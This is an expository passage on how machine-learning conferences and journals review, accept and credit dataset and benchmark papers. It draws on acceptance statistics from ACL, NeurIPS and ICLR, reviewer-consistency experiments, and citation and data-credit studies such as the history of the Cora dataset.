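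In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a separate track for papers that correct earlier ones, citing the dataset track as a precedent. They considered the objection that good critiques already get into main tracks, and gave the same prize-winning reinforcement-learning paper as an example. They replied that critiques have a harder time in review because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and sometimes have ties to its authors. They admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal. If every neglected kind of work got its own track, though, the main track would be left for new methods, which critics say is roughly what it is already.

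By 2022 the track's chairs were already calling it a prestigious venue whose papers were "treated as first-class work on par with algorithms work" (Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track*). In the same post they wrote that people still often undervalue work on datasets. The chairs were recruiting authors and reviewers at the time, and the track still had separate proceedings, so their claim of equal status was probably as much an aim as an observation.

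A separate track was probably the right choice in 2021. It needed only a few hundred volunteers, while COLING's neater approach would have required thousands of main-track reviewers to learn new rules about anonymity, licences and hosting. The largest drawback, a separate proceedings volume, lasted a year.

### Other places to publish a dataset

NeurIPS was late to give datasets and benchmarks their own venue. NLP researchers have had the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC) since 1998. It held its 13th meeting in 2022, and *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (Ducel, Fort and colleagues, 2022) treats it and ACL as two major international conferences. LREC is a completely separate conference, so it has no main track for its papers to be compared with. SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, and ISWC, the International Semantic Web Conference, have resource tracks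 inside larger conferences, as NeurIPS does.

Scientists in many fields also publish in data journals, which print "data papers" that describe a dataset without necessarily drawing conclusions from it. Vanschoren and Yeung thought these journals focused on the data itself more than on its use in machine learning.

Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, compared 4,041 papers published between 2015 and mid-2023 in two data journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, with 232 dataset papers from the first three years of the NeurIPS track. They used a program built around a language model to search each paper for the information that machine-learning researchers want.

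| Information present | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Maintenance policy | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |

For the journals, the figure on social concerns covers only datasets about people. Papers at the venue that asked for this information were far more likely to contain it. In the journals, too, authors reliably supplied what the submission guidelines explicitly requested, such as how they had collected the data. In *Scientific Data*, 12.4% of papers stated limits on generalisation, compared with 0.7% in *Data in Brief*.

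This doesn't prove that the NeurIPS rules caused the difference. About 91% of the NeurIPS papers came with a documentation attachment, which Giner-Miguelez and colleagues added to the paper before searching it. Many authors had filled in templates that ask almost the same questions as the study did. The subjects also differ, and someone who publishes soil chemistry measurements may not expect anyone to train a model on them, so has less reason to warn about it. The journal papers go back to 2015, when hardly any recorded such limits, although even in 2022 only about 12% did. The program also counted a vague sentence the same as a careful page.

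Comparing NeurIPS before and after the rules would give better evidence, but it published fewer than five dataset papers a year before them, too few for a useful comparison. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) offers a partial substitute, a comparison of dataset papers from several conferences between 2022 and 2024. Papers at CVPR, which had no strict policy on documentation, were the least likely to report labelling guidelines and quality checks. Accepted and rejected NeurIPS submissions were documented similarly. This suggests that authors improve their documentation before they submit, not that reviewers filter out poorly documented papers, although careful authors may also prefer a conference that values care.

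Two of the numbers in the table are less favourable to NeurIPS. Its papers described who had collected the data no better than the journ
papers did, so the labellers remained anonymous, like ImageNet's. NeurIPS also required a maintenance plan for every new dataset, but the program found a maintenance policy in only 54% of the papers. The program may have missed some, or a plan may have said where the data would be stored but not who would fix it. But reviewers probably accepted many papers without a maintenance plan.

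Some of the track's supporters soon wanted a journal as well, and DMLR, the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research*, opened for submissions in October 2023. It joined JMLR's family of journals, with Guyon among its editors-in-chief. Its founders complained that the NeurIPS track ran only once a year and had rejected more than 60% of its submissions in 2022, so researchers who had fixed their papers had to wait another year to resubmit. They thought this particularly discouraged students. The second deadline that NeurIPS had just abandoned would have partly solved this problem. The founders also wanted room for longer papers, and for research on how to make good datasets as well as the datasets themselves.

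A journal can review papers all year round. In the first volume of *DMLR*, an article by Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2024) went from submission to publication in six months, including a revision. That may not be typical, since Merve Gürel, a co-author, was also the journal's executive editor and the article was about the new field itself. A drawback for students is that employers need to have heard of the journal, a problem the NeurIPS track had just overcome.

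## 2021 to 2026: what reviewing records show about dataset and software papers

The program chairs of ACL 2023 had authors label every submission by kind, and they published the acceptance rate for each label. One of the chairs, Anna Rogers, had complained three years earlier that reviewers routinely rejected resource papers. The critics of NLP reviewing had no count of those rejections. The founders of the NeurIPS track knew how few dataset papers the conference had accepted, but they didn't report how many it had rejected.

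### Acceptance at ACL 2023

Authors ticked one or more of 11 contribution types when submitting a paper. Rogers and colleagues compared outcomes for 3,847 papers that went through the conference's own reviewing. The conference accepted 46.9% of them, for either the main programme or the companion volume, *Findings*.

| Contribution type | Share of papers | Accepted with this label | Accepted without it | Odds ratio |
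|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction studies | 2.1% | 66.25% | 46.51% | 2.26 |
| Software and pre-trained models | 12.1% | 56.75% | 45.56% | 1.57 |
| Data resources | 19.0% | 49.25% | 46.37% | 1.12 |
| NLP engineering experiments | 61.5% | 46.66% | 47.33% | 0.97 |

Engineering experiments are the closest category in the table to algorithmic papers, since the label covers most papers that propose a method to improve on the state of the art. Compared with papers that lacked the label in question, engineering experiments did slightly worse, data papers slightly better, and software papers a good deal better.

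The last column converts each pair of acceptance rates into odds, the number of acceptances for every rejection. Data papers had odds of 0.97 (49.25 ÷ 50.75) and other papers 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.12. The same calculation for software gives 1.31 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.57. A ratio of 1 would mean that papers with and without the label were accepted at the same rate. Software papers were about 25% more likely to be accepted than papers without the label (56.75% compared with 45.56%), not 57% more likely, because the ratio of 1.57 compares odds rather than acceptance rates.

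About 730 papers had the data label. With that many, chance could shift the difference of 2.9 percentage points by about four points either way, so the true gap probably lies between one point against data papers and seven points in their favour. In the invented example of a student choosing between projects, reviewers accepted 25% of method papers and 15% of dataset papers. A ten-point penalty would have been obvious at ACL 2023.

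Papers with different labels also differ in other ways, so Rogers and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how each of several properties relates to the outcome while holding the others fixed. It included five of the contribution types, whether the paper was long or short, which languages it studied, whether it had already appeared online, and whether its authors had complained about the reviews. Software (p = 0.0001), reproductions and theory were statistically significant predictors of the outcome, but data resources were not (p = 0.11). If the data label had no bearing on the outcome, chance would still produce an association at least that strong about one time in nine.

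None of these properties helps much in predicting what happens to a particular paper. The regression had a pseudo-R² of about 0.01, where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall acceptance rates. It picked the right outcome out of three (main programme, *Findings* or rejection) for 52% of the papers that the chairs held back to test it. Always guessing "rejection" would have been right about 53% of the time. A different formula, which used reviewers' scores and the recommendations of area chairs and their senior colleagues, was right 90% of the time.

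If reviewers were unfair to datasets, dataset creators would complain more, so the regression could hide part of the penalty by controlling for complaints. But the unadjusted rates in the table don't show a penalty either.

### Explanations other than fair reviewing

Rogers and colleagues were "pleasantly surprised" by these results. The results are more believable coming from someone who had argued the opposite, although the chairs had also designed measures to protect unusual papers and would have been glad to see those measures work.

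The labels overlap heavily. The shares of all 11 types add up to 166%, so the average paper had about 1.7 labels, and many papers must have combined a method with something else. A paper that proposed a method and released the trained model could count under both engineering and software. The software advantage may therefore belong largely to method papers that came with code or a model, and may not extend to someone who maintains a library and has no new method to report. The data label also doesn't separate a paper about a dataset from a paper about a method that needed one.

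The chairs had also changed how they assigned reviewers, matching them to papers by the contribution types they said they wanted to review, as well as by subject and language. About 85% of reviews came from someone interested in the paper's contribution type, so a dataset paper was unlikely to get three reviewers who all thought datasets weren't research. Authors could flag bad reviews, and they flagged only 152 of 12,606 reviews for objecting to the paper's contribution type. Rogers and colleagues said they couldn't tell how much of the good result was due to the matching. ACL 2023 is good evidence that a conference can review resource papers without penalising them, but one that ignores contribution types when assigning reviewers might get a different result.

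Rogers and colleagues checked whether data papers succeeded because of the dedicated Resources and Evaluation track, where the area chairs presumably liked datasets. In that track, the acceptance rate was 48.4% for papers with the data label and 48.2% for papers without it. In all the other tracks together, it was 49.5% for data papers and 46.3% for other papers. Data papers therefore did no worse when they competed with methods for translation or summarisation, which is evidence against the idea that they need a separate track, at least where their reviewers have asked for such papers.

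The Resources and Evaluation track did well in the main programme, although Rogers and Augenstein had feared in 2020 that data papers would end up mainly in *Findings*. The conference accepted 28.2% of direct submissions to that track for the main programme, compared with 20.7% of direct submissions to all tracks. I use the rates by track because the published rates by contribution type combine *Findings* with the main programme. The track also handles papers on evaluation methods, so the figure isn't purely about datasets.

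The hardest problem in interpreting acceptance rates is that authors choose where to submit. NLP researchers can send their modest datasets to LREC, the conference on language resources, and only their best ones to ACL. If this made data papers at ACL better than the average submission, equal acceptance rates would hide a penalty against them. Nobody has measured the quality of the submissions independently, so the records can't show whether such a penalty exists.

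The records could show a disadvantage, because they showed one for short papers. The main programme accepted 23.5% of long papers and 16.5% of short ones. Reviewers gave short papers lower scores even though the chairs had warned them about the problem, written a separate definition of soundness for short papers and asked for separate quotas. Any disadvantage for data papers that year was too small, or too well hidden by selection, to appear in the same way.

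### What happened when NeurIPS reviewed papers twice

Reviewers disagree a great deal, which acceptance rates don't show. ACL (2023) reported agreement of about 0.3 among a paper's three reviewers, where 1 would be perfect, and similar agreement at two other recent NLP conferences. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment, which Rogers and Augenstein cited, is the best-known measurement of how this disagreement affects decisions. The two program chairs who ran it re-analysed the results seven years later.

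Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the process in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They chose the papers at random from 1,678 submissions and also split the reviewers at random, but they divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had enough expertise. Authors had to answer two sets of reviews. The decisions for the 166 papers that completed the process were as follows.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
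|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which is a little better than the 57% disagreement that Rogers and Augenstein quoted. Few papers were accepted, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 60%.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence treated each of about 6,000 review scores as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general leniency, and that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. Program chairs can correct for leniency, because a lenient reviewer is lenient with every paper. After that correction, shared quality and personal opinion each account for almost exactly half of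 the remaining variance.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers that could be traced, it was 0.22, which is weak but real. Both correlations use the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers don't dominate. Reviewers were better at spotting papers that nobody would cite than at telling a good paper from a very good one. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

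The near-zero correlation is partly a statistical effect. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. But reviewers were also asked whether the work might have a major impact, and their answers correlated with citations at only 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggested that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier for others to cite.

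Cortes and Lawrence didn't sort the papers by type of contribution, so the experiment doesn't directly test how resources fare, but it does bear on how conferences should review them. A dataset is most useful if other researchers adopt it, and reviewers who can barely predict the influence of methods are unlikely to do much better with datasets. They can check whether the files open, whether the licence allows reuse and whether the labels are right. A review form that gave more weight to these checks, and less to guesses about significance, would rely on judgements that reviewers are better able to make.

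Cortes and Lawrence also recommended separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which the program committee would combine by an agreed rule. In 2014, reviewers gave one overall score and each weighed the criteria privately. That year's instructions invited them to count "unique data" as a sign of significance, so the official criteria already recognised datasets. But a reviewer who cared mainly about originality could still give a useful but unoriginal dataset a 4 out of 10 without anyone knowing why. With separate scores, the conference would have to decide openly how much originality a dataset needs.

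Cortes and Lawrence, the chairs, also pointed out that committees can agree with each other and still be wrong, since they could all be rejecting the same type of paper for the same bad reason. If errors are inevitable, the chairs preferred random ones. The difference matters for a rejected dataset because the earlier calculation, in which resubmission mostly cancelled the effect of harsh reviewers, assumed a fresh chance at every conference. That assumption is reasonable if the first rejection came from an unlucky set of reviewers, but a dataset that every committee dislikes for the same reason will never get in.

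### Do reviewers check the data?

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* proposes a way to make reviews of datasets less a matter of opinion. Its scheme, DataRubrics, has ten headings:

- where the data came from
- who or what labelled them
- how new they are
- how the makers created them
- what role they play in training or testing models
- what instructions the labellers followed
- how anyone checked the result
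- which human languages the data cover
- which other notations, such as chemical formulas, they cover
- whether the code is public

For each heading, a person or a language model picks from defined answers, gives a reason and cites the passage in the paper that supports the answer. A paper that says only "experts labelled the data" would have no passage to cite under several headings.

Experts applied the scheme by hand to 100 submissions to the NeurIPS track from 2022 to 2024. Accepted and rejected papers in this sample were documented about equally well, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for well-documented datasets. Even with 50 papers in each group, chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

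The experts found the job difficult. After one expert had labelled each paper and a second had checked the labels, the team rechecked 100 of the answers with the help of a language model and found that 26% were still wrong. In many cases the experts had confused labels written by people with labels generated by a model, and this distinction is one of the most important things to know about a recent dataset. These specialists had a form designed for the purpose, so an ordinary reviewer with several papers to read in a few weeks would probably miss more.

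Reviewers who can't easily judge the quality of the data may rely on more visible features, such as the number of examples or languages. The team had heard of reviewers rejecting datasets for being too small or covering too few languages, but described these stories as anecdotal. A larger study has since counted instances of one version of this complaint.

### Datasets in languages other than English

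In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) looked for reviewers who judged a paper by the language it studied instead of by its merits. In one example, a reviewer asked for tests on Japanese when the paper was explicitly about Korean. The same request would be fair if the paper had claimed to work for many languages, so the researchers compared each comment with the paper's stated scope. At least three people with a background in NLP labelled each of 529 passages from reviews. The researchers tried six language models on the same passages and used the most accurate one to search 15,645 reviews from NLP conferences between 2023 and 2025.

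The model also sorted the papers by type of contribution, so this is one of the few studies to compare reviewers' comments on dataset papers with their comments on methods papers.

| Main kinds of contribution | Reviews | Unfair criticism of the language | Unearned praise for the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 4,544 | 0.66% | 0.11% |
| NLP applications | 7,613 | 0.80% | 0.33% |
| Empirical analysis | 3,567 | 1.21% | 0.36% |
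| Data and benchmarking | 4,423 | 2.19% | 1.06% |

Reviewers of data papers were more than three times as likely as reviewers of modelling papers to make an unfair criticism of this kind. If each paper had three reviews and the criticisms were independent, about one data paper in 16 would get at least one such criticism, compared with one modelling paper in 50. In most of the unfair comments that the researchers studied by hand, reviewers demanded that the work extend to other languages. In others, they dismissed its likely impact, asked why the authors had chosen the language they studied, or treated English as the standard for every other language.

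Language probably explains much of the gap between data and modelling papers. Reviewers showed some bias, for or against, in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for English. A dataset has to be in some language, but researchers can present a method as suitable for any. Barkhordar and colleagues examined language and contribution type separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether an English dataset gets worse reviews than an English method. Whether the bias comes from language or contribution type may matter little to someone building the first labelled collection in Bengali, who faces the same objection either way.

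The study also can't show how many rejections these comments caused. Public reviews come mostly from accepted papers, so if unfair reviews led to rejections, the true rates are higher. At ACL 2023, however, Rogers and colleagues found no significant link between studying a language other than English and the final decision (p = 0.17). Reviewers were again carefully matched to papers that year, and nearly 64% of the reviews of such papers came from someone who had offered to review work on at least one of the languages.

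### Conference figures from 2024 to 2026

Few conferences publish acceptance rates by type of contribution. CVPR's *Three of the Hottest Topics in Computer Vision Today* (2025) names the most popular subjects among 13,008 submissions, but gives only an overall acceptance rate of about 22%. NeurIPS reported that its dataset track accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024 and its main track 25.8%, though papers in the two tracks weren't competing with each other.

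Position papers, which argue for a point of view, provide a little evidence for ICML. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, classified 191 of them from the two conferences. The 44 that criticised an existing benchmark had an acceptance rate of 65.9%, slightly above the 59% for the whole group, so reviewers evidently didn't penalise that kind of work. Only three of the papers released a dataset, and two of those were accepted. The sample also omits rejected papers that their authors withdrew from public view, so none of these rates reliably indicates a new author's chances.

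The largest set of records comes from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, where datasets and benchmarks are one of 21 subject areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Submissions on datasets and benchmarks rose by 459% between 2024 and 2026, while total submissions rose by about 160%. The area's acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points.

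This fall was roughly in line with the fall across the whole conference. ICLR accepted about 31% of the papers it reviewed in 2024. For 2026, ICLR (2026) reported accepting 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. The rate was about 28.5% among papers that completed review, so the overall rate dropped by about three or four points. Datasets and benchmarks therefore kept their relative position while the number of submissions in the area grew more than fivefold. Researchers don't seem to have been discouraged from submitting such papers, although many were probably responding to the demand for tests of language models. The change in the rate also doesn't show whether datasets were treated fairly in 2024.

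Xu and colleagues found that acceptance rates at ICLR varied widely by subject. Over the six years, they ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers on radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Even among papers with average scores near 5 out of 10, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful 6.6%. Those are the extremes, and a typical pair of topics in 2026 differed by about six percentage points at that score. Area chairs may have good reasons to treat equal scores differently, for instance if reviewers in one subject are known to be strict.

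These differences complicate any test for prejudice against resources. Comparing dataset papers with method papers that got the same scores would miss any prejudice in the scores themselves, and could make an area chair's sensible correction look like favouritism. Comparing acceptance rates alone can't distinguish unfair reviewing from weak submissions. To tell these apart, researchers would need a judgement of quality that didn't come from the conference's own reviewers.

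Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, as one such outside judge. The model picked the better paper from pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions, and they combined a very large number of these choices into a ranking. The model and the reviewers differed most over certain subjects. The model would have accepted 12% of learning theory papers, compared with the reviewers' 50%, and 56% of robotics papers, compared with the reviewers' 32%. Overall, the model picked 41% of the papers the reviewers had accepted, compared with about 31% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues considered this agreement roughly as good as that between two human committees.

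The papers the model selected averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the reviewers' selection and an expected 8.6 for a random one. The model's selection was biased towards papers from prestigious institutions, which may attract citations regardless of merit. Still, a conference could evidently accept a different mix of subjects and have as much influence, at least as measured by citations. High citation counts for the papers a conference accepts therefore can't alone justify accepting few dataset papers.

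## 2021 to 2026: what citation records show about datasets

After a conference accepts a dataset paper, other researchers may cite it more than a typical algorithmic paper, or hardly at all. People in the field have described both outcomes.

A fair comparison would use papers from the same conference and year, because a well-known venue brings readers and older papers have had more time to collect citations. It would also match papers by topic, because papers in areas with few publications are at a disadvantage, as Mohammad (2020) warned in *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature*. A dataset of Bengali speech and a new method for English translation could therefore have very different citation counts even if readers valued datasets and methods equally.

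### Dataset and method papers at ACL

In *The Nature of NLP*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2024) went through 1,995 abstracts by hand and labelled each sentence that described a contribution, such as a new dataset, a new method or new knowledge about an existing dataset. They trained a language model on these labels and ran it on the abstracts of 28,937 NLP papers. They compared citations for 352 papers from the ACL 2018 conference, all of which had at least five years to collect them, but did not match the papers by topic.

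| Contribution in the abstract | Papers | Mean citations | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 154 | 137.7 | 64 |
| New method | 310 | 122.2 | 58 |
| New task | 270 | 116.0 | 56 |
| New knowledge about methods | 280 | 127.8 | 56 |
| New knowledge about datasets | 219 | 121.1 | 56 |

Papers with a new dataset lead papers with a new method by 13% on the mean and 10% on the median. In the invented example of ten datasets, one famous dataset raised the mean while the typical one did badly, but here the typical dataset paper did slightly better too. Papers that studied existing datasets did about as well as papers with new methods. The 277 papers from ACL 2017 show a similar pattern, with means of 140.7 for datasets and 131.5 for methods. (On their project's web page, *The Nature of NLP* (2025), the researchers wrote that dataset papers get fewer citations than method papers,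 but their own tables contradict this.)

The lead is small enough to be due to chance. A single paper with 2,400 citations adds nearly 16 to the mean of a group of 154, about the size of the whole gap. Pramanick and colleagues reported no significance test.

The groups also overlap. Since 154 and 310 add up to 464, and there were only 352 papers, at least 112 of the 154 dataset papers must also have offered a new method. At most 42 offered a dataset without one. If exactly 112 papers offered both, the means in the table would be consistent with about 107 citations per paper for those with only a dataset or only a method, and about 149 for those with both. In that case, a dataset alone would bring no more citations than a method alone, and the extra citations would go to papers that offered both.

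Some of the 154 papers may not have introduced datasets. The language model labelled about 45% of the 28,937 papers as introducing a new dataset. In the hand-labelled abstracts, new datasets made up 2.2% of the labels. Even if each of the 5,890 labelled sentences had two labels, that would be about 260 dataset labels, enough for at most 13% of the abstracts. At ACL 2023, where authors labelled their own submissions, 19% chose the data label. The language model probably overcounted new datasets, which would tend to hide any real difference in citations between datasets and methods.

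A stricter test could use NeurIPS papers from 2022, when the dataset track joined the main proceedings. A researcher could pair each of the track's 163 papers with a main-track paper on the same topic, by authors with a similar citation record, and ask people to judge what each paper contributed. After four years, the researcher could compare the two groups' median citation counts and count the papers in each group with few or no citations. Reading a sample of the citing papers would show how many used the dataset or method and how many only mentioned it. Like other citation studies, this one would leave out rejected papers.

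### A few datasets get most of the use

Much of the evidence on how researchers use datasets comes from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from published papers and recorded the dataset and task for each. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues used its records for their prize-winning study at the NeurIPS track in 2021. Because the records included tasks, the team could tell when researchers had used a dataset for something other than its original purpose.

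*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) summarises two other results from the study that found a concentration on a few datasets from elite institutions. Those institutions became more dominant over time, and NLP was an exception to the general trend because its researchers introduced and used new datasets more than average. The citation counts from ACL may therefore be a poor guide to computer vision.

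Ott and colleagues also used Papers With Code to examine 3,765 benchmarks in NLP and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among all the datasets on the site, the top 10% in NLP and the top 5% in vision were used by as many papers as all the rest combined. Some of the neglected benchmarks may have had more users than the site recorded, because Ott and colleagues estimated that it had captured only about a third of state-of-the-art results.

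To find out what made a dataset popular, researchers took datasets whose first recorded results were from 2018 and compared 20 of the most used with 20 of the least used.

| | 20 most used | 20 least used |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of papers with results | 14 | 2 |
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 |
| Median number of sub-benchmarks | 2 | 1 |
| Had its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |
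| First or last author at a leading university or company | 50% | 20% |

None of the 20 neglected datasets had its own leaderboard, while seven of the popular ones did. This doesn't prove that leaderboards attract users, because a team that expects many users has more reason to build one. Starting in a competition made no visible difference to a dataset's popularity, but only five of the 40 datasets had started that way.

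The last row looks like the Matthew effect, but the famous institutions may also make better datasets or have more colleagues who try them out. The evidence for any difference is also weak, because chance would produce a gap as large as ten datasets against four, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.

Cohen and Marcireau (2026), in *LAND*, measured the same kind of concentration in the small field of neuromorphic engineering. Neuromorphic engineers build sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system, such as cameras that report changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. Cohen and Marcireau catalogued 423 neuromorphic datasets and counted citations to the papers that introduced them. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes and wealth, to measure how unequally the datasets shared these citations.

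| Dataset | Citations this year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2% |
| B | 3 | 5% |
| C | 5 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 20% |
| E | 80 | 100% |

When the datasets are ordered from least to most cited, their running total of citations forms a curve. If every dataset had 20 citations, the curve would be a straight diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The actual curve lies below the diagonal, with an area of 0.174 beneath it. The Gini coefficient is the area between the two lines divided by the area under the diagonal, or (0.5 − 0.174) ÷ 0.5, which is about 0.65. The coefficient ranges from 0, when all the datasets have equal shares, to nearly 1, when one dataset has nearly all the citations.

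The coefficient for neuromorphic datasets in 2025 was also 0.65, the highest of any year in the study. Chance accounts for some of this. If all datasets were equally attractive and averaged one citation a year, the coefficient would still be about 0.52. With an average of ten citations a year, it would be only about 0.18.

Researchers' habits probably matter more. The median paper that cited any neuromorphic dataset cited only one, and many papers cited the same few. A handful of surveys cited dozens of datasets each, up to 92, so many of a little-known dataset's citations may come from surveys that were only listing what exists.

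Cohen and Marcireau noted that 0.65 is similar to the Gini coefficient for citations worldwide, so people who write algorithmic papers probably face a similar lottery. Dataset makers may still lose more, since a failed dataset can waste more months of work.

### Citations per dollar

*The Power of Data Communities* (McCullum, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2025) used funding as a rough measure of the effort behind a dataset. It compared MIMIC, a collection of hospital records from MIT popular for medical AI, with three other health resources. One of these, OpenSAFELY, is a platform where researchers run programs on patient records without seeing the records.

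| Resource | Funding | Citations | Years of citations | Citations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | $14.4 million | 6,528 | 8 | 452 |
| OpenSAFELY | $53.7 million | 5,965 | 5 | 111 |
| UK Biobank | $525.5 million | 7,185 | 9 | 14 |
| All of Us | $2,160 million | 852 | 6 | 0.4 |

(McCullum and colleagues printed 12 for OpenSAFELY in the last column, but their own totals give 111.)

The researchers credited MIMIC's efficiency to its community of users. The organisers have held 46 "datathons", or group data-analysis events, for these users in 21 countries. A simpler explanation is that the projects did different things. UK Biobank holds genetic and other data on 500,000 volunteers, while MIMIC reuses records that a hospital had already made. OpenSAFELY's citation count is inflated because the paper that people cite also reported findings about COVID-19. Several of the researchers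 work in the laboratory that developed MIMIC, so they had an interest in the result.

The study includes no algorithmic papers for comparison, and adding them fairly would be hard. The most and least efficient of these four resources differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so an average for "datasets" would depend almost entirely on which ones a researcher included.

### How dataset makers lose credit

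All these studies treat citations as a sign of use, but a dataset can collect many citations from people who never used it. Ott and colleagues took 20 benchmark datasets and read 365 of the papers that cited them. Only a small fraction of these papers reported a result on the benchmark, and only 14 reported a new state of the art. Some of those that reported no result may have trained a model on the data, but many presumably mentioned it only in passing.

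A dataset can have many users who never cite it. Silvello (2026) argues in *Data Citation for Large Language Models* that informal mentions of datasets persist partly because there is no common standard for referencing them.

Other citations go to the wrong paper. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning Indexer*, observed that the paper that made a dataset popular is often a different one from the paper that introduced it, and that the first may get most of the citations while the second gets few. Their field, graph learning, applies machine learning to networks of linked items, and one of its most popular datasets is Cora, a network of computer science papers. Its history has four steps:

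1. In 2000 Andrew McCallum and colleagues described a web portal called Cora, which sorted computer science papers by topic and recorded which papers cited which.
2. In 2003 Qing Lu and Lise Getoor made a dataset from part of this collection. They also set the task that researchers still use it for, which is to predict a paper's topic from its words and its citation links.
3. In 2008 Prithviraj Sen and colleagues made minor changes to it.
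4. In 2016 Zhilin Yang and two colleagues made further minor changes for a paper about a learning method.

The 2016 version became the standard, and many researchers cite only the 2016 paper, so an algorithmic paper now gets cited for data that other people gathered. Researchers who look further back usually stop at Sen's paper. They often also credit it with PubMed, a similar dataset that came from a different group in 2012. Ma and colleagues think such mistakes spread because researchers learn about a dataset from method papers and copy the reference.

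It isn't obvious who deserves credit for Cora. McCallum's group collected most of the data, but Lu and Getoor turned the group's portal into a benchmark by defining a task for it. Ma and colleagues admit that either paper could count as the original source.

In graph learning, the version of a dataset in use often comes from a different paper than the original. Ma and colleagues traced the history of 38 datasets on their platform and found this was true of 37. Neuromorphic researchers also build on each other's data. One team, for example, added labels for tracking several objects at once to DSEC, an existing set of driving recordings. A later researcher who cites only the tracking dataset gives no credit to the people who made the recordings.

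Even more dataset makers can go uncited when benchmarks are merged. SuperGLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, combines eight smaller benchmarks, and an author who reports a SuperGLUE score may cite only SuperGLUE. Ott and colleagues recommend including several sub-benchmarks in a benchmark because this makes it more useful and slower to go out of date. Their advice is sensible, but it would leave more dataset makers dependent on a citation to somebody else's paper. The organisers of BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 language tasks, avoided this by listing its more than 400 contributors as authors.

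New versions can also split a dataset's credit. MIMIC has had four versions, each with its own paper, and McCullum and colleagues had to add up the citations to all four papers to get their total. A hiring committee that looked up only the latest paper would see far fewer citations.

### Repairing the record

FORCE11, an organisation that works on scholarly communication, has published principles under which a dataset deserves its own citation, in a form that both people and computers can read. To make this possible, DataCite and other bodies give datasets persistent identifiers, which keep working when the files move to a new address. An index can then count citations to the data separately from citations to a paper about it. But researchers still have to include the identifier in their reference lists, and Silvello reports that adoption is far from universal.

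Identifiers are also awkward for data that keep changing. A researcher may use only the rows of a database that matched a particular search on a particular day. A reader could get the same rows again only if the reference included the search and the version of the database.

Ma and colleagues proposed splitting the citation record, so each dataset on their platform comes with a file that lists separate references for its original source, any intermediate versions, the current version and the tasks defined on it. An author can copy all of them without tracing the dataset's history, and anyone who finds a mistake can correct the file. This would fix most of the errors with Cora with very little effort. Authors could still copy only part of the list, though, and an author who tests a method on ten datasets might need 30 or 40 references for the data alone.

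A scheme called transitive credit would deal with long chains by dividing the credit from each citation. Suppose the makers of a new benchmark assign 40% of their credit to an older dataset it builds on, and the makers of that dataset assigned half of theirs to the people who made the recordings. If the benchmark gets 100 citations, its makers keep 60, the makers of the older dataset get 20 and the people who made the recordings get 20. The calculation is easy, but somebody has to choose the percentages, and the obvious candidates are the latest authors, who gain by keeping as much credit as possible. Silvello and a colleague have worked out ways to divide credit automatically within a database that records where each entry came from, but most machine-learning datasets don't come with such records.

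Other remedies do not use citations. The Make Data Count project develops measures of how much people use a dataset, much as OpenML counts the experiments run on each dataset. These measures would include users who cite nothing, but they depend on where the data are stored. Cohen and Marcireau found that the repositories that track downloads hold only a small fraction of neuromorphic datasets. Many of the rest are in individuals' file-sharing accounts, where they are harder to find and can disappear when the owner changes jobs.

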